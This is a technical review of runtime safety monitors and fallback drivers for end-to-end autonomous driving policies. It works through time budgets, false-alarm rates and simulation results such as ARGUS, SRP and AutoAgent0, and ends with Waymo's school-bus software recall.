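The car can therefore stop in time only if the violation begins at least 26.25 metres before the line. If it begins at 20 metres, the car crosses the line at about 31 km/h and stops 6.25 metres beyond it, perhaps in the path of a cyclist. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared of braking, the required distance rises to 35.6 metres. The monitor needs an estimate of the road's grip, or it has to assume poor grip and act earlier.

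Waiting for three violations means the car travels further before braking, but it prevents a single misread image from causing emergency braking. If the detector wrongly reported red in 1 per cent of images, at random, the probability of three errors in a row would be one in a million. But detector errors are often not random. If the detector mistakes a red advertising sign for a traffic light, it may do so in every image, so repeating the check adds delay with little benefit.

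The budget also shows a gap in the property. Suppose the policy brakes for the light at a gentle 3 metres per second squared and then releases the brakes too soon. At 6 metres before the line, the car is travelling at 6 metres per second and needs exactly 6 metres to stop after a violation. From there on, *d* is smaller than *s*, so the property does not apply and the monitor does not respond. If it did, a car that rolled on without accelerating until its brakes took hold would overshoot the line by at most 0.75 metres. Engineers therefore need another property that forbids the policy from releasing the brakes once it has begun to stop for a red light.

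### Causes without a runtime signal

A runtime monitor cannot measure some causes of failure, such as a gap in the training data. Kou and colleagues give 20 causal scenarios for their motorway system, and only three clearly describe something a car could measure directly: errors in sensor calibration, delays between modules and delays in messages to the driver interface. A monitor can measure a late message by its time stamp, for example. Most of the other scenarios concern development, such as too few images of debris, poor labels or a training objective that gives too little weight to predicting lane changes.

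For these causes, engineers have to monitor a substitute, such as how much an image differs from the training data. A common method of out-of-distribution detection turns each camera image into a list of numbers, measures how far these lie from the numbers for the training images, and raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a threshold. If 99 per cent of ordinary images pass, a monitor that checks ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through.

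Uncertainty is another substitute. Engineers can train five copies of a policy from different random starting points and measure how far apart their planned paths are. A wide spread suggests that the training data did not determine what to do. But if all five copies learned from recordings without tunnel entrances, they may make the same mistake at one, with little spread between their paths.

Both substitutes can raise false alarms and miss real hazards. An unfamiliar building beside the road may trigger an alarm even though it is harmless, while a washed-out lamp can be missed because it covers so few pixels that the whole image looks ordinary. Only experiments can show how often the alarms coincide with real driving errors.

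Some causes outside the car have a more specific signal. A car with a map of traffic lights can calculate the sun's position from the time and place and predict when the sun will be behind a light. This monitor is simple and needs no camera, but it covers only low sun.

In *Enhancing Safety Assurance for Automated Driving Systems* (2023), Su, Kang and colleagues used simulation to decide which causes to monitor. They injected faults into an object detection module under different weather and light conditions and found that the module was vulnerable to solid objects covering the camera. They concluded that the car's anomaly detector should look for blocked images. This instruction is more useful than "detect unfamiliar inputs" because engineers can block a lens and test whether the detector responds.

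### Monitors of outcomes

The red-light property concerns the outcome, a path that crosses the line on red, regardless of whether the sun, the training data or something else might have misled the policy. It therefore also covers causes that nobody has listed.

However, an outcome monitor needs trustworthy perception that does not share the policy's errors, and it may act later. In the emergency brake example, a monitor that measured only the distance to the object ahead would have responded to all three causes of the throttle fault, but only once the distance fell below 2.4 metres, when the hazard already existed. A monitor that predicts the outcome, for instance from the time to collision, can act somewhat earlier. A monitor of causes can act earlier still, because it can detect a blocked lens a hundred metres before the junction, or while the car is still parked.

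Outcome monitors and cause monitors work best together when the cause monitors detect conditions that would also impair the outcome monitor's perception, such as glare, a blocked lens or delayed images. Cause monitors are less valuable for detecting a badly trained policy, because an outcome monitor already covers that problem as long as its own perception works.

### Choosing a response

An alarm helps only if the response leaves the car in a safer state, which is harder to judge when several hazards are present. In *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, Gleirscher and Kugele (2018) give each hazard a phase. The hazard can be inactive, active or mitigated, or it can have contributed to an accident. The state of the car is the list of these phases. One state is better than another only if at least one hazard is in a better phase and none is in a worse one.

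Suppose the car is about to run a red light and another car is following closely, but far enough back for normal driving. The hazards of entering on red and of a rear collision are (active, inactive). Hard braking changes this to (mitigated, active). Neither state is better under the rule, because one hazard has improved and the other has worsened. Gleirscher and Kugele therefore attach probabilities, costs and severities, which a planner can use to compare the options. The calculation grows quickly with the number of hazards. Ten hazards with four phases each give 1,048,576 possible states, although the method can merge states that are equivalent for mitigation.

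A monitor can also keep a system safe but make it useless, for example by stopping a car from crossing any junction with traffic lights so that it never runs a red one. *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems using Model-checking* addresses this through *permissiveness*, the extent to which a monitor leaves the system free to do its job. Its method starts from hazards in a risk analysis and uses a model checker, a program that searches a model of the system's behaviour, to produce rules that keep the system safe and meet a permissiveness requirement.

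### The monitors in UniSTPA and HySAFE-AI

Kou and colleagues end their analysis by designing three monitors. The EgoMotion Monitor assesses the car's motion, the Perception Monitor assesses the quality of perception, and the Trajectory Monitor checks whether the planned path is reasonable. A decision module then uses the type and severity of the risk to select one of four responses: asking the driver to take over, reducing performance, "functional escalation", or deactivating the system.

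The time budget rules out some of these responses in some situations. If a driver needs five seconds to take over, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 metres in that time, so a takeover request made 30 metres before a red light is too late. Deactivation does not help either unless something else then drives the car. Kou and colleagues do not define functional escalation or give thresholds, time limits or a rule for matching risks to responses. They also do not say whether the Trajectory Monitor has its own source of information about traffic signals.

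The design also reports the monitors' findings to the developers. They can, for example, use problems found by the Trajectory Monitor to improve the library of test scenes, and those found by the Perception Monitor to guide retraining. Even an imprecise alarm can therefore be useful. The car cannot determine what is wrong from an "unfamiliar image" alarm, but engineers may see from the recording that the training data lacks tunnel entrances.

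Pitale and colleagues' policy monitor checks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, with a separate calibration for networks that store their numbers with fewer bits. It also checks whether predictions are consistent over time and whether the path matches the text command. The safety evaluator applies rules and the laws of motion, and the arbitrator selects the highest-confidence path that passes both.

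At the red light, a policy that misreads the signal with high confidence could pass the policy monitor, because its path would be smooth, certain and consistent. The safety evaluator would then need the colour of the light, and Pitale and colleagues do not specify where it gets this. They also describe the planner as producing the car's path, without a set of alternatives, so the arbitrator may have nothing to choose from. They do not say what the car does if every path fails.

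They acknowledge that the extra computation may add delay but do not measure it. At 15 metres per second, the car gets 1.5 metres closer to the line with every additional 0.1 seconds of delay. Neither group built or tested its monitors, so both designs are best read as lists of functions a real system would need.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a safety argument

A hazard analysis leads to monitors for dangerous behaviour. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy start instead from the safety case, which rests on assumptions that may become false after the car goes on sale. Before launch, they go through the argument and ask what could happen in operation to defeat each claim and each piece of evidence. They call such an event counter-evidence. For each item of counter-evidence, they define what to monitor, the criterion for judging it and the trigger for action.

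Their example is the part of a safety case that covers object detection in an automated vehicle. It produces nine monitoring requirements, including these.

| Claim or assumption | Monitor | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection is as good on the road as it was in tests | Missed pedestrians across the fleet | The rate per 1,000 miles exceeds the test rate by 10 per cent |
| The car drives in the conditions developers expected | Light levels, surfaces and colours in camera images | Images fall outside the range of the tests |
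| The camera stays calibrated | Time since the last calibration | More than six months |
| The evidence applies to the installed software | Software version | The car runs a version that nobody has approved |

Most of these monitors take longer than a fraction of a second to act. Some are office procedures, such as reading maintenance records, which Hawkins and Ryan Conmy also count as runtime monitors. When a monitor triggers, engineers assess which claims are affected. They may find good reason to believe the car is still safe, for instance because another sensor makes up for the weakness. Otherwise they can limit the car's speed, keep it out of certain places or ground the fleet.

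Monitoring the software version is especially relevant to end-to-end policies, because a monthly retraining replaces the network that the test evidence covers. The monitor ensures that a retrained policy does not drive under the approval given to the previous version. STPA of the driving car would not normally produce this monitor, since a new version is not an unsafe control action.

The pedestrian trigger is hard to use in practice because a car cannot count the pedestrians it has missed unless another sensor, a later image or a person reviewing the recording reveals them. The number of misses also varies by chance. If the test rate was one miss per 1,000 miles, about a quarter of 1,000-mile stretches would contain two or more misses even with no change in performance. To tell a 10 per cent increase from chance with 95 per cent confidence, the fleet would have to drive at least 270,000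 miles. A maker should therefore specify the distance over which to count misses when it sets the trigger.

Going through a safety case in this way makes clear why each monitor is needed, but Hawkins and Ryan Conmy leave evaluating their monitors in operation to future work.

### Limits and parallel systems in production cars

Comma.ai ships a simpler monitor with openpilot, its driver-assistance system. According to *openpilot 0.11*, the company has supplied driving models trained end to end since 2021. *openpilot 0.10* notes that one driving mode still used a conventional program instead of a learned model to follow the car ahead.

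On its *Safety* documentation page, comma.ai derives two main requirements from a hazard and risk analysis and an FMEA. The driver must be able to retake control immediately with the brake pedal or the cancel button, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The steering limits follow an international standard. The car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways with the strongest steering they allow.

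The limit corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared, if the acceleration is constant. At that acceleration, the simulated car in Ghalan and colleagues' study would leave its lane in about 0.74 seconds. An attentive driver has some time to react, but a distracted one may respond only after the car has left its lane.

A separate device between openpilot's computer and the car enforces the requirements. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the device keeps a variable that permits or blocks control messages. Switching on cruise control permits them, and pressing the brake must always block them immediately. The device also limits what the messages can contain.

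The monitor's limits do not depend on the neural network, so comma.ai can retrain the policy without weakening the evidence for them, which is a rare advantage for a learned driver. The monitor achieves this by ignoring the car's surroundings, so it needs no perception but cannot detect a red light or a pedestrian. Comma.ai accepts this because openpilot is a Level 2 system, which requires constant driver attention, and argues that "doing nothing is always a safe option". At a red light, however, doing nothing is the unsafe control action, and the argument holds only if the driver brakes. The same design would therefore not be enough for a car without an attentive driver.

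NVIDIA uses a much larger safeguard in its DRIVE AV software, which it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end system does the core driving, and a conventional safety system runs beside it for redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA says in its post on the car's Euro NCAP safety award that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. NVIDIA describes the conventional part on its product page as a safety-certified perception and planning system, and says the learned part runs Alpamayo, a model from the same family as the one Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested.

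A parallel system with its own perception can in principle detect a red light that the learned policy has missed, which openpilot's limits cannot do. It can also supply a fallback path if the learned one fails. But these claims come from the company's descriptions of its product, and even with separate software, both systems could fail from the same cause, such as low sun blinding their cameras. The systems will also sometimes disagree when the learned one is right, for instance when it recognises that a police officer is waving the car through a red light. A rule that always favours the conventional system would then stop the car unnecessarily, while a rule that favours the system with higher confidence could let the car act on a high-confidence error.

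## Simulation experiments with monitors and fallback drivers

Researchers have used simulation to measure how often a monitor catches errors and how well the fallback drives afterwards, neither of which a company's description of its safeguard shows. The basic design dates from 1998, when the *Simplex architecture* paired a high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one that takes over when a monitor detects danger. In recent experiments, the high-performance controller is often a learned driving policy.

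### How ARGUS takes over from a policy

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor and a rule-based fallback driver on three published end-to-end policies. The monitor checked for three hazards: collision, failure to obey a red light or stop sign, and *stalling*, in which the car stands still where no signal requires it to stop.

The monitor turns the camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings, then predicts all movements over the next 3 seconds in 60 steps. It assumes that the car follows the policy's planned path, other vehicles keep their current acceleration and steering, and pedestrians keep walking at the same speed in the same direction. Since these predictions get worse with time, the monitor gradually enlarges the car's outline to 130 per cent of its real size and other vehicles' outlines to 200 per cent. If two outlines overlap, a collision is possible.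 To reduce false alarms, the monitor counts it only if the predicted moment of impact is no later than it was one frame earlier. If the impact keeps moving further into the future, the policy is probably already avoiding it.

The monitor represents stop signals as invisible boxes on the road. The box for a stop sign is 3 metres square, and the monitor reports a hazard if the car would pass through it without stopping.

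The monitor stores its latest results in buffers. In the final settings, the fallback takes over when at least four of the last five frames show a collision or stop-signal hazard, or when every entry in a separate buffer shows stalling. As written, the rule requires more than four such hazard frames, but other settings in the paper make sense only if reaching the threshold is enough. The policy gets control back after 20 consecutive frames without a hazard.

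The fallback plans a smooth curve to the next navigation point and searches for a detour wherever the curve crosses an obstacle. It sets the speed with the *intelligent driver model*, a formula from traffic research for following the vehicle ahead:

acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s*\*/*s*)²], with *s*\* = *s*₀ + *vT* + *v*Δ*v*/(2√(*ab*)).

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its desired speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δ*v* the speed at which the gap closes. The desired gap *s*\* depends on a minimum distance *s*₀, a time margin *T*, the maximum acceleration *a* and the braking deceleration *b*. On a clear road the car speeds up towards *v*₀, and it brakes as *s* shrinks towards *s*\*. Wang and colleagues extend the model by treating every predicted collision partner, obstacle and stop signal as a vehicle ahead. The fallback calculates a speed for each and uses the lowest.

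### Results on 240 routes

Wang and colleagues ran the tests in the CARLA simulator, on 220 routes from the Bench2Drive benchmark and on 20 much longer routes. The Bench2Drive routes cover 44 kinds of traffic situation. They repeated each experiment five times. They tested three policies: UniAD, VAD and TCP, which plans both a path and direct controls from camera images. Guan and colleagues date TCP to 2022 and the other two to 2023, so the results are weak evidence of how much a current policy would gain.

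Each policy drove in three setups: alone, with ARGUS using its camera-based map, and with ARGUS using a perfect map from the simulator. A route counts as a success if the car finishes in time without a violation.

| Bench2Drive result | Policy alone | With ARGUS | With ARGUS and perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, success rate | 14.55% | 32.73% | 38.64% |
| UniAD, success rate | 14.09% | 39.55% | 52.27% |
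| VAD, success rate | 17.27% | 39.09% | 44.55% |
| TCP, collisions per km | 8.23 | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| UniAD, collisions per km | 10.66 | 4.90 | 3.90 |
| VAD, collisions per km | 10.67 | 5.16 | 4.14 |

ARGUS more than doubled every success rate and roughly halved the collisions, but the cars still collided four or five times per kilometre. The benchmark fills its routes with hazards, so these rates do not apply to ordinary roads. On the 20 long routes, however, the success rate was zero with and without ARGUS. UniAD covered about 2 per cent of the distance without ARGUS and 9 per cent with it.

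The fallback helped more with emergency braking than with overtaking. UniAD's success rate rose from 20 to 65 per cent in emergency braking, but only from 13 to 22 per cent in overtaking. TCP and VAD did not improve at overtaking with camera perception, although both did with a perfect map. The car must detect an obstacle for either manoeuvre, but to overtake it must also detect that the next lane is free.

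All violations of stop signals disappeared with perfect perception, but 0.17 to 0.26 per kilometre remained with cameras. As with the red-light monitor, the hard part is perceiving the signal.

In a smaller test, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the fallback. With the plain intelligent driver model, UniAD succeeded on 10 per cent of routes. Adding detours raised this to 20 per cent, treating hazards as vehicles ahead raised it to 50 per cent, and doing both raised it to 60 per cent. With only ten routes, each one accounts for 10 percentage points, but most of the benefit seems to come from braking for more kinds of hazard.

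### The headline figures

Wang and colleagues report that ARGUS raised the driving score by an average of 150.30 per cent, a figure that combines two very different results. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and falls with each violation.

| Routes | Average score alone | Average score with ARGUS | Average of the three policies' relative gains |
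|---|---|---|---|
| Bench2Drive | 42.4 | 65.3 | 53.88% |
| 20 long routes | 0.57 | 1.76 | 246.72% |

The mean of the two gains, 53.88 and 246.72 per cent, is 150.30 per cent. The second gain is large because the policies started with scores below 1 out of 100. VAD, for example, went from 0.37 to 1.60, an increase of 332 per cent, but the car was still almost as unable to finish the routes. The gain of about 23 points on Bench2Drive is a better summary.

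The claim that ARGUS prevents 64.38 per cent of violations is also based on an average. It averages six reductions, one for each of three kinds of violation on each of two sets of routes, so stalling counts as much as a collision. On Bench2Drive, stalling fell by 75 per cent and collisions by 51 per cent.

The paper also offers a formal guarantee that the car stays safe or returns to safety in the next frame. The guarantee covers only the three chosen hazards and assumes accurate perception and movement predictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not address sensor faults or control delays. In their experiments, the cars collided about four times per kilometre even with a perfect map, so either the movement predictions were often wrong or many of the collisions were of kinds that the proof leaves out. The proof argues that the fallback keeps the car from running into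 whatever is ahead, but not that it stops another vehicle from hitting the car from the side.

The proof also assumes that the car can brake as hard as the fallback commands. Wang and colleagues set the braking parameter *b* to 20 metres per second squared, about twice what tyres allow on dry asphalt, and the acceleration *a* to 11, also beyond most road cars. A high value of *b* makes the fallback brake later. When a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 metres per second, the desired gap is 15.3 metres with their settings, but would be 21.6 metres if *b* were 6. They do not report how hard the simulated cars braked. Engineers would have to choose feasible values for a real car and repeat the tests, and the success rates might change.

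### What 365 milliseconds per frame means on the road

The monitor took about 365 milliseconds per frame, almost all of it spent building the map from camera images. With the simulator's perfect map, it took about 4 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues consider the delay acceptable because the monitor runs in parallel with the driving policy, UniAD, which takes longer, at 535 milliseconds per frame. However, a monitor that is faster than the policy can still react too late.

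The fallback takes over only after four hazardous frames. At 20 frames a second, that is 0.2 seconds of simulated time, and a simulator can pause while the software calculates. On a real road, the same hardware would take about 1.5 seconds to produce four results, or 2.1 seconds if the monitor has to wait for a new path from UniAD each time.

At 15 metres per second, the car travels 22 or 32 metres in that time. The red-light monitor's time budget allowed another 22 metres for the brakes to build pressure and stop the car, for a total of 44 or 54 metres. The monitor's 3-second prediction covers only 45 metres at this speed, so the car would barely stop in time in the first case and would hit a stationary obstacle in the second. At 5 metres per second, roughly the speed in the paper's collision examples, the car would need about 14 metres to stop, and the prediction covers 15. Faster hardware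 could solve this problem, but the published results do not show that ARGUS works in real time at town speeds.

### Rare hazards and false alarms

The ARGUS monitor had a detection rate of 0.942 and a precision of 0.639, averaged over the three policies. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as necessary if it came within 3 seconds before a violation. This definition is awkward because a successful takeover prevents the violation that would prove it necessary. They do not explain how they counted such cases.

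A larger problem is that the precision applies to routes full of hazards. On ordinary roads, most driving is safe, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose engineers divide driving into 3-second windows, of which one in 10,000 is hazardous. The monitor detects 94 per cent of the hazardous windows and raises an alarm in 1 per cent of the safe ones.

| One million windows, or 833 hours | Alarm | No alarm |
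|---|---|---|
| 100 hazardous windows | 94 | 6 |
| 999,900 safe windows | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Of the 10,093 alarms, 94 are real, so the precision is about 0.9 per cent. The monitor would raise a false alarm every five minutes. To keep the precision at 64 per cent, it could raise an alarm in no more than about one of every 19,000 safe windows.

Waiting for several hazardous frames before a takeover reduces false alarms. In the ten-route test with UniAD, precision was 0.300 when a single hazardous frame triggered a takeover and 0.667 when four of five frames had to be hazardous, and the monitor caught every violation in both cases. When eight of ten frames had to be hazardous, it caught only half of the violations. The best setting also depends on how hard the fallback driver brakes after a false alarm.

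Earlier monitors had the same trade-off. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) mentions several kinds from before 2025, including some that use an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses each camera image and tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder reconstructs familiar scenes well, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar one. Other monitors used the policy's own uncertainty. Both approaches raise false alarms in scenes that are unusual but harmless.

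### Warnings from inside the policy

A newer approach trains the monitor on actual failures. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents SRP, a monitor that takes as input the values a policy computes internally while planning a path. SRP requires a modular policy with separate internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the map. It leaves the policy's weights unchanged.

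Each of these representations contains many elements, for example one for each nearby vehicle. SRP gives every element a risk score, which is a weighted sum of its numbers, with different weights for road users, the car and the map. It combines the scores ℓ₁ to ℓ<sub>*N*</sub> into

log[(e<sup>ℓ₁</sup> + … + e<sup>ℓ<sub>*N*</sub></sup>)/*N*].

Suppose nine elements score 0 and one scores 5. The ordinary average is 0.5, which hides the dangerous element, while the formula gives about 2.8. Without the division by *N*, the dangerous element would also stand out, but every additional parked car would raise the score. The monitor then converts the result into a number between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if it exceeds a set threshold.

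Liang and colleagues let three policies drive the 220 Bench2Drive routes and recorded their collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They labelled every frame in the 2 seconds before such a failure as dangerous. They trained the monitor on 132 routes, used 44 to choose settings and tested it on the other 44. The table gives results when the monitor raises alarms in at most 5 per cent of safe frames.

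| Policy | Failures with a warning | Average warning time, counting misses as zero | Best other monitor, failures with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7% | 0.70 s | 50.5% |
| UniAD | 72.5% | 1.12 s | 57.3% |
| VAD | 71.3% | 1.23 s | 73.9% |

SRP ranks individual frames better than the alternatives. For UniAD, a randomly chosen frame before a failure scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for a monitor that detects sudden changes in the planned path. But this led to clearly more failures being caught only with UniAD, as the table shows. For the other two policies, SRP mainly gave earlier warnings.

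Excluding missed failures, warnings came about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average. At 15 metres per second, a stationary obstacle 1.5 seconds ahead is 22.5 metres away, and the car needs about 22 metres to stop, so a typical warning is just early enough if the car reacts at once. In robotics, *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) measures warning time against an estimated point after which the failure is unavoidable, which is more useful than measuring it against the time of the crash.

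Alarms in 5 per cent of safe frames add up to 3 minutes of false alarms per hour of safe driving, far too much for a monitor that triggers emergency braking. The threshold in these tests also came from the test routes, so Liang and colleagues repeated the test on new routes with thresholds fixed in advance. On 220 new Bench2Drive routes, the monitor warned of 69 to 72 per cent of failures and raised alarms in 2.7 to 6.4 per cent of safe frames. On 20 long routes, it warned of 50 to 68 per cent of failures. The method therefore works on unfamiliar routes in the same simulator, though less well on long ones.

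SRP is fast, adding between 2 and 6.5 milliseconds per frame, because the policy has already done most of the calculation. This reliance is also a weakness, since the monitor gets all its information about the road from the policy. If glare washes out a red light before the policy has represented it, the monitor may have nothing to detect. And because the monitor was trained on one network's failures, a maker would have to test it again, and probably retrain it, every time the policy was retrained.

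Other research gives mixed support for monitoring a policy's internal state. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that internal representations improve on the raw inputs mainly for simple behaviours, so monitors that read them may be less useful in complicated traffic, where a warning would be most valuable. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports a gap between perceiving and acting in driving models that reason in words. Adding a hazard to 24 reconstructed scenes raised one policy's rate of frontal collisions from about one in four runs to about four in five. If a policy represents an obstacle but does not brake for it, a monitor that reads the representation may well help. *Drive the Thoughts* proposes a related check that compares the planned path with the policy's own explanation, which could catch cases where the explanation describes a stop but the planned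 path continues.

Liang and colleagues tested only warnings and did not connect SRP to a fallback, so their results do not show how many of the failures a car could have avoided.

### Safe driving that fails the journey

A car can fail its mission without driving unsafely. If it stays in the left lane as its motorway exit approaches, it may be safe at every moment but will miss the exit. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a monitor for such errors. The monitor uses the checkpoints the car must pass, its destination, the areas it must avoid and its remaining fuel budget.

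Before the car carries out a command such as a lane change, the monitor predicts the car's state several steps ahead. It rejects the command if any predicted state is too close to a collision or the road edge, or if the car could no longer complete its mission. A fallback then keeps the car in its lane and slows it down.

Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in highway-env, a much simpler simulator than CARLA, and inserted faults into the commands. The faults made the car skip a checkpoint, sent it towards a restricted area, or delayed it until it could not finish within its budget. They tested each safeguard in 108 runs.

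| Safeguard | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Prediction, driving safety only | 48% | 0% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, no prediction | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission rules with prediction | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The zeros for the safety-only monitors are expected, because these monitors were not given the mission rules. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative. Without prediction, the monitor detected 41 per cent of the faults and activated the fallback about 30 times per run, yet no more missions succeeded than with no safeguard, because the monitor usually acted too late to save the mission. Predicting further ahead raised the success rate from 52 per cent with one step to 72 per cent with four, but eight steps barely changed it further.

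The experiment provides little evidence about unknown faults because Tsai and Hariri inserted only faults that broke the rules they had given the monitor. The commands also came from a rule-based planner. In a pilot with a small learned highway policy and 36 runs per method, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent. Neither the planner nor the learned policy was an end-to-end policy that works from camera images. However, the monitor would need only such a policy's planned route and position, so it could also be applied to a monolithic network.

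In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback was active but did not prevent mission failure. In 24 of them, the car also failed to drive safely. Late or missing detection contributed to only nine. A more sensitive monitor would therefore have helped less than a better fallback, particularly in dense traffic, which was present in 21 of the failures.

### Stopping and recovering

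A fallback that only brakes can score very well if researchers count only collisions. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer braked in CARLA when the learned layer missed an obstacle, but most of the tests ended once the car had stopped, so they could not show whether it would have reached its destination. For this reason, Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose separate measures of the danger a monitor removes, the danger that remains, and the performance the system loses because of the monitor.

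*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows all three in one experiment. Its rule-based check examines each planned path for collisions, lane keeping and progress. If every path fails, a language model that can interpret images chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or passing an obstacle, and the same check examines that manoeuvre. The researchers added these parts one at a time to SparseDriveV2, a newer policy than those in the ARGUS tests, and tested them on a CARLA benchmark of unusual situations.

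| Version | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With the path check | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better perception for the check | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| With perfect perception and recovery | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The path check removed almost four fifths of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because a car stops when it rejects a dangerous path and has no alternative. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destinations but caused nearly three times as many collisions as stopping, so a manufacturer has to decide how many extra collisions it will accept to get cars moving again. Older methods did worse in a separate comparison on 160 routes. The unaided policy succeeded on 63.8 per cent of them, compared with 55.6 per cent when a rule braked whenever the safe distance was too short and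 46.3 per cent with a monitor based on the policy's uncertainty.

The same safeguard raised UniAD's success rate from 32 to 69 per cent, but raised that of BridgeDrive, a stronger policy, only from 85 to 90.3 per cent. Part of UniAD's gain comes from better sensing, because UniAD drives with cameras alone and the safeguard adds lidar and separately trained detectors for pedestrians and static obstacles. A manufacturer could also have given the policy itself better sensing.

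The language model takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre. That may be acceptable when the car is standing behind a parked lorry, but it is far too slow when a pedestrian steps into the road, so the fast path check has to handle such emergencies alone.

### When the policy and the monitor fail together

A detection rate of 94 per cent seems to promise that a monitor will remove 94 per cent of the danger. Suppose a policy makes a hazardous error at a rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour, or once in 10,000 hours. If the monitor misses 6 per cent of these errors and the fallback handles all the others, the remaining rate is

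10<sup>−4</sup> × 0.06 = 6 × 10<sup>−6</sup> per hour.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of the policy's errors also defeat the monitor through shared perception. The monitor still misses 6 per cent of the other errors. The remaining rate becomes

10<sup>−4</sup> × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.06) ≈ 2.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour,

about four times as high. The German benchmark of one severe accident in 100,000 hours, or 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, lies between the two results. If every remaining error caused a severe accident, the car would meet the benchmark in the first case and miss it in the second.

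Improving the monitor's accuracy would hardly lower the rate. Even if the monitor missed only 1 per cent of the independent errors, the rate would be about 2.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. Halving the share of common errors, for example by adding a sensor that works in glare, would lower the rate to about 1.5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>.

The 20 per cent figure is invented, but the ARGUS results suggest that perception matters a lot. With a perfect map, the monitor's detection rate rose from 0.942 to 0.970, which eliminated about half of its misses. A measured detection rate already includes any common causes that occurred during the test, but not those the simulator cannot reproduce, which may be the most important ones on the road.

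Retraining can also lower the detection rate without any change to the monitor. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) describes this effect in robotics, where learning removed many easily visible failures and left the less visible ones. Suppose a driving policy makes 100 errors, 80 easy to detect and 20 hard. The monitor catches all the easy ones and 14 of the hard ones, or 94 per cent. Retraining then removes 70 of the easy errors, and the monitor catches 24 of the remaining 30, or 80 per cent. Six errors escape in both cases, so the car is no more dangerous, but a maker that applies the old 6 per cent miss rate to the 30 remaining errors would expect fewer than two to escape.

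False alarms can also cause collisions. The monitor with a false alarm every five minutes has 12 an hour. If the car brakes hard each time and one such braking in a million causes a rear-end collision, false alarms cause 1.2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> collisions per hour. That is twice the rate of hazardous errors that the monitor misses in the independent case, so a safety calculation has to include the fallback's unnecessary interventions as well as the missed errors.

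## What crashes, recalls and investigations show

Cars on public roads encounter hazards that nobody built into a simulator, and when the cars fail, their makers may have to explain why to a regulator, which in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). An NHTSA investigation usually starts with a *preliminary evaluation*, which the agency can upgrade to an *engineering analysis*. It can also open a *recall query* if it doubts that a recall has fixed the problem. A recall of a robotaxi's software doesn't normally require a workshop visit, because the maker installs a new version remotely, sometimes weeks before it files the recall.

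Of Tesla, Waymo and Cruise, only Tesla describes its driving software as end-to-end. The most detailed recent filings concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo has published research on an end-to-end driving model, but its recall filings do not describe the robotaxi software that way. They mention separate functions, such as predicting what other road users will do. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, also had separate functions for perception and for responding to collisions. The Waymo and Cruise cases are therefore evidence about how makers find and fix hazards, not about end-to-end policies.

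### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) quotes the Austin school district as saying that one car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

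Waymo explained the cause in its filing to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

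The hazard came from the interaction of the two functions. An analyst who examined each one separately might have found nothing wrong, since giving way to a bus is normally good. An analyst using STPA would start from the unsafe control action, "the car moves off while the bus is loading", and look for its possible causes. The filing does not identify Waymo's analysis methods, so the case cannot show whether STPA would have found the problem.

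Waymo's field monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Engineers identified the cause in October while investigating an increase in such events. Waymo installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. Waymo linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

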